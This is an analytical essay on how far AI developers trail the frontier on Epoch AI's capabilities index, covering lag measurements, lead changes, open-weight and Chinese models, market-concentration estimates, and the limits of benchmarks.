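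One measures a follower's time lag from the date when the best available model passed the follower's score. The best score rises in steps, so the lag depends on which step one uses. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes three methods, which give different lags for DeepSeek's R1. R1 came out in January 2025 with a score of 139.7, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and o1 (142.7, December 2024). It was one month behind measured from o1, the next model above it, four months behind measured from o1-mini, the next one below, and about two months behind measured from Epoch AI's trend line. The writer prefers a trend line but notes that it can hide a change of pace.

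The counts below use the model above, which gives followers the shortest lag. A developer counts as within three months of the frontier on a given day if its best model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had released by three months earlier.

### The number of developers since 2023

The first four rows of the table come from Epoch AI's scores and release dates as of 1 September 2026. The last row adds later scores for the leading models, so its counts are minimums.

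| Date | Best score | Developers within 3 months | Developers within 12 months | Gap between first and fifth developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 126.2 | 1 | about 7 | 9.3 points |
| 31 December 2024 | 142.7 | 1 | 9 | 11.6 points |
| 31 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2 | 8 | 8.6 points |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 2 | 10 | 6.1 points |
| 30 November 2026 | about 174 | at least 3 | at least 8 | – |

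The twelve-month count for 2023 is rough. The scores begin in January 2023, so a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 stands in for the best model of late 2022. Alibaba fell only 0.3 points short of that version's score.

The three-month counts are also sensitive to small differences. The count for the end of 2025 included OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 when it needed 150. The uncertainty in that score is more than two points, so a count of three would be just as reasonable. By September 2026 the count included Anthropic but not Google, because Google's best model had only reached a level that OpenAI had passed in March. Google rejoined in October with Gemini 4 Argon.

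OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in every twelve-month count. The rest of the group has changed a good deal:

- During 2024, DeepSeek, xAI, Alibaba and Microsoft joined, while Stability AI and the Chinese start-up 01.AI dropped out.
- During 2025, Moonshot and Zhipu joined, while Meta, Mistral and Microsoft dropped out.
- By September 2026, Meta had returned and Thinking Machines had joined with a model called Inkling-Small, 17 months after the company's launch.

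Yearly counts miss developers that were within twelve months of the best model only briefly. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, came within that limit in February 2026 but was just outside it by September. Mistral has fallen further behind. The model it released in April 2026 scored 142.5, a level that OpenAI had passed 16 months earlier.

Meta is the only developer to have left the yearly counts and returned to them, though the counts miss some shorter absences, such as Mistral's from March to July 2024, when it was outside the twelve-month limit. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, and by that September the model was more than a year behind. Meta re-entered the group in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind. Muse Wonder, released in October, may have brought Meta closer to the top. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Muse Wonder succeeded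 in 6 per cent of attempts, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 4.8 and Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2. Three Claude models did better, with 9.2 to 10.8 per cent. These differences are small, and tax is only one subject.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead, starting when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

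These figures make the lead look less secure than it was, because they include changes between models from the same company. In eight of the 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The lead passed between developers only nine times, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever held it. Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led for 80 per cent of the time, Anthropic for 15 per cent and Google for 5 per cent. OpenAI's three longest periods in the lead each lasted six to seven months.

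Some of the changes in rank may not be real. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range around its score was nearly seven points wide.

Anthropic and OpenAI have held the lead since June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, which GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched.

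### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about seven points, behind the best models overall. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

The lag in months and the gap in points don't match well. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point gap equals almost seven months of progress. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the gap in points includes the leader's newest model, which the lag can't yet include.

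More recent estimates of the lag are longer, but each covers a single subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (October). In cybersecurity, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's best models of March and April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Open-weight models may be weaker in these subjects than in others, so the figures don't show that the overall lag has grown.

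The measured gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, the same model was almost seven months behind. *How far behind are open models* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

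Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. In July 2026 the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI had passed between February and March, so it was four to five months behind. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the figures for open-weight models and for Chinese models largely describe the same companies.

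### Whether only two developers lead

In late November 2026 Parekh called the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google.

Parekh and Pejic were answering different questions. Parekh relied on the tie at 174 between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models, and on the two companies' similar finances. Pejic was forecasting who could afford to continue. He expects OpenAI to have trouble raising money after Anthropic's share sale, while Google has its own chips, cloud and products through which it can offer its models. He also writes that three companies dominated until recently, so his argument doesn't establish that OpenAI's models have fallen behind.

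Google's distance from the leaders depends on whether it is measured in time or capability. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, three points behind the leaders and level with a Claude model from about six weeks earlier. By the end of November the best score had jumped to about 174, leaving Argon far behind in capability, by about eight points. Google was still close in time, because the first model to reach Argon's level had done so less than three months earlier. Google has released newer models since Argon.

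Other rankings disagree about the order. Early in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, followed by SpaceX, Moonshot, Zhipu and Google. *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the same firm's revised index in late October. Google had released better models by then, but the firm had also changed its tests, so we can't tell from the two rankings how much of Google's rise came from the models. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They thought Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was much improved but overrated.

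The order also varies by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Customers could therefore reasonably name different leaders depending on whether they want proofs or code.

Under a three-month limit, three is a more defensible count of frontier developers than two, and Meta may be a fourth. Two developers shared first place on the broadest index in late November, but counting only those two would exclude a company that had topped another general ranking a month earlier.

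### Why estimates of concentration disagree

Estimates of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for AI in 2026 range from about 490 to about 3,800, because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | HHI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released | about 490 | a 2026 paper |
| Models released from January to August 2026 | 1,112 | calculated from Epoch AI's list |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
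| Estimated share of the market for running models | 2,086 | Du |
| Business spending on direct access to models | about 3,800 | calculated from shares that Pejic cites |

Counts of released models give the lowest figures, but they are a poor measure of market power. An index of 490 is equivalent to about 20 firms of equal size. Epoch AI's list is a good record of releases, with 58 models from 13 developers in those eight months, but it counts a model that hardly anyone uses the same as one with hundreds of millions of users. Alibaba, with nine models, looks larger than Anthropic, with seven. A developer can also raise its share by selling one generation in several sizes, as OpenAI did with the three versions of GPT-5.6 it released on the same day.

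Du's figures are closer to what economists usually mean by concentration, but they rest on estimated shares because few developers publish comparable sales. The fall in Du's index between early 2023 and early 2026 also depends heavily on OpenAI, which accounts for 4,225 of the 4,558 points in 2023 and 1,156 of the 2,086 points in 2026. The other developers' combined contribution rose from 333 points to 930. The market became less concentrated because OpenAI lost share, while a few of its rivals became large. If OpenAI's true share in 2026 was 40 per cent instead of 34, and the others' shares were proportionally smaller, the index would be about 2,370.

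The highest figure covers a narrower market. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what businesses spend on direct access to models, nearly twice OpenAI's share. Anthropic's share contributes 3,025 points, and OpenAI's adds nearly 800. Pejic points out that the estimate misses much of Google's business, because Google sells AI as part of its office software and cloud. Even so, one firm can dominate the most profitable part of a market that looks competitive as a whole.

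### What the scores leave out

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks usually *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. On the benchmark in the earlier example, a model with an ability of 170 should score 98.2 per cent and one with an ability of 180 should score 99.8 per cent. That ten-point difference in ability represents about nine months of progress, but it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a few badly written questions. Saturation therefore makes followers look closer to the leader than they are, unless testers keep adding harder benchmarks.

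Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. Epoch AI writes that open-weight developers may do this more aggressively, in which case its index understates how far behind they are. The index also includes some results that developers published themselves and may have chosen because they look good. Epoch AI tries to correct for this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Artificial Analysis now keeps 60 per cent of the tests in its index hidden, which makes it harder to tune models to them.

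High scores don't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If customers care mostly about such work, a lead of several points on the index may be worth less to them than it appears.

Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI re-estimates them all whenever it adds new results. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in September and 169 in October, although the model was the same. Comparing scores from different months can therefore show a false gain of two or three points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between pairs of models.

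The largest omission from these counts is models that developers keep for themselves. Parekh describes a rare measure of one, which OpenAI published in November. The measure, log-perplexity, shows how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-6 Astra is at about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra at about 0.76 and an unreleased model at about 0.73. The unreleased model's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, was therefore larger than GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over its predecessor. Each company calculates the measure on its own data, so nobody can use it to compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google. The counts in this section cover only public models, and the distance between the developers' best models could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

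### How the record fits the three views

The record supports the view that useful intermediate systems keep followers close, but not its prediction that the number of developers will grow with income. Developers founded in 2023 or later, including xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines, came within a year of the best model. The gap between the first and fifth developers roughly halved between the end of 2024 and September 2026, even though the best score was rising quickly. Over the same period, the number of developers within twelve months of the best model rose only from nine to ten. OpenAI's annual revenue was on course to grow more than ninefold between 2024 and 2026. If income limited the number of competitors, such a large increase should have supported a larger group.

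The nearly constant number of frontier developers in a fast-growing market matches what Sutton's theory predicts when firms spend their income on quality. The view that revenue from useful intermediate systems funds a race only a few companies can afford also fits the very top, where the best model has always come from one of the same three companies since 2023. This view fits the trend less well, because the number of developers within three months of the best model has risen from one to at least three. It also doesn't explain how companies with much smaller budgets stay within a year of the leaders. Copying and cheaper methods explain that more easily.

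The view that the leader pulls away has the least support so far. OpenAI's early lead was the longest, but Anthropic and Google have both since overtaken the company. The best evidence for this view comes from autumn 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was higher than the earlier trend predicted. Epoch AI's trend line gives 168 for that date, though rescoring may account for two or three points of the gap. Two developers reached 174 within weeks of each other, so any growing lead is shared by two companies.

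Whether the pair is leaving the other developers behind depends on how long the others take to reach the same level. If Chinese developers keep to their average lag of seven months, one of them should score 174 by about June 2027.
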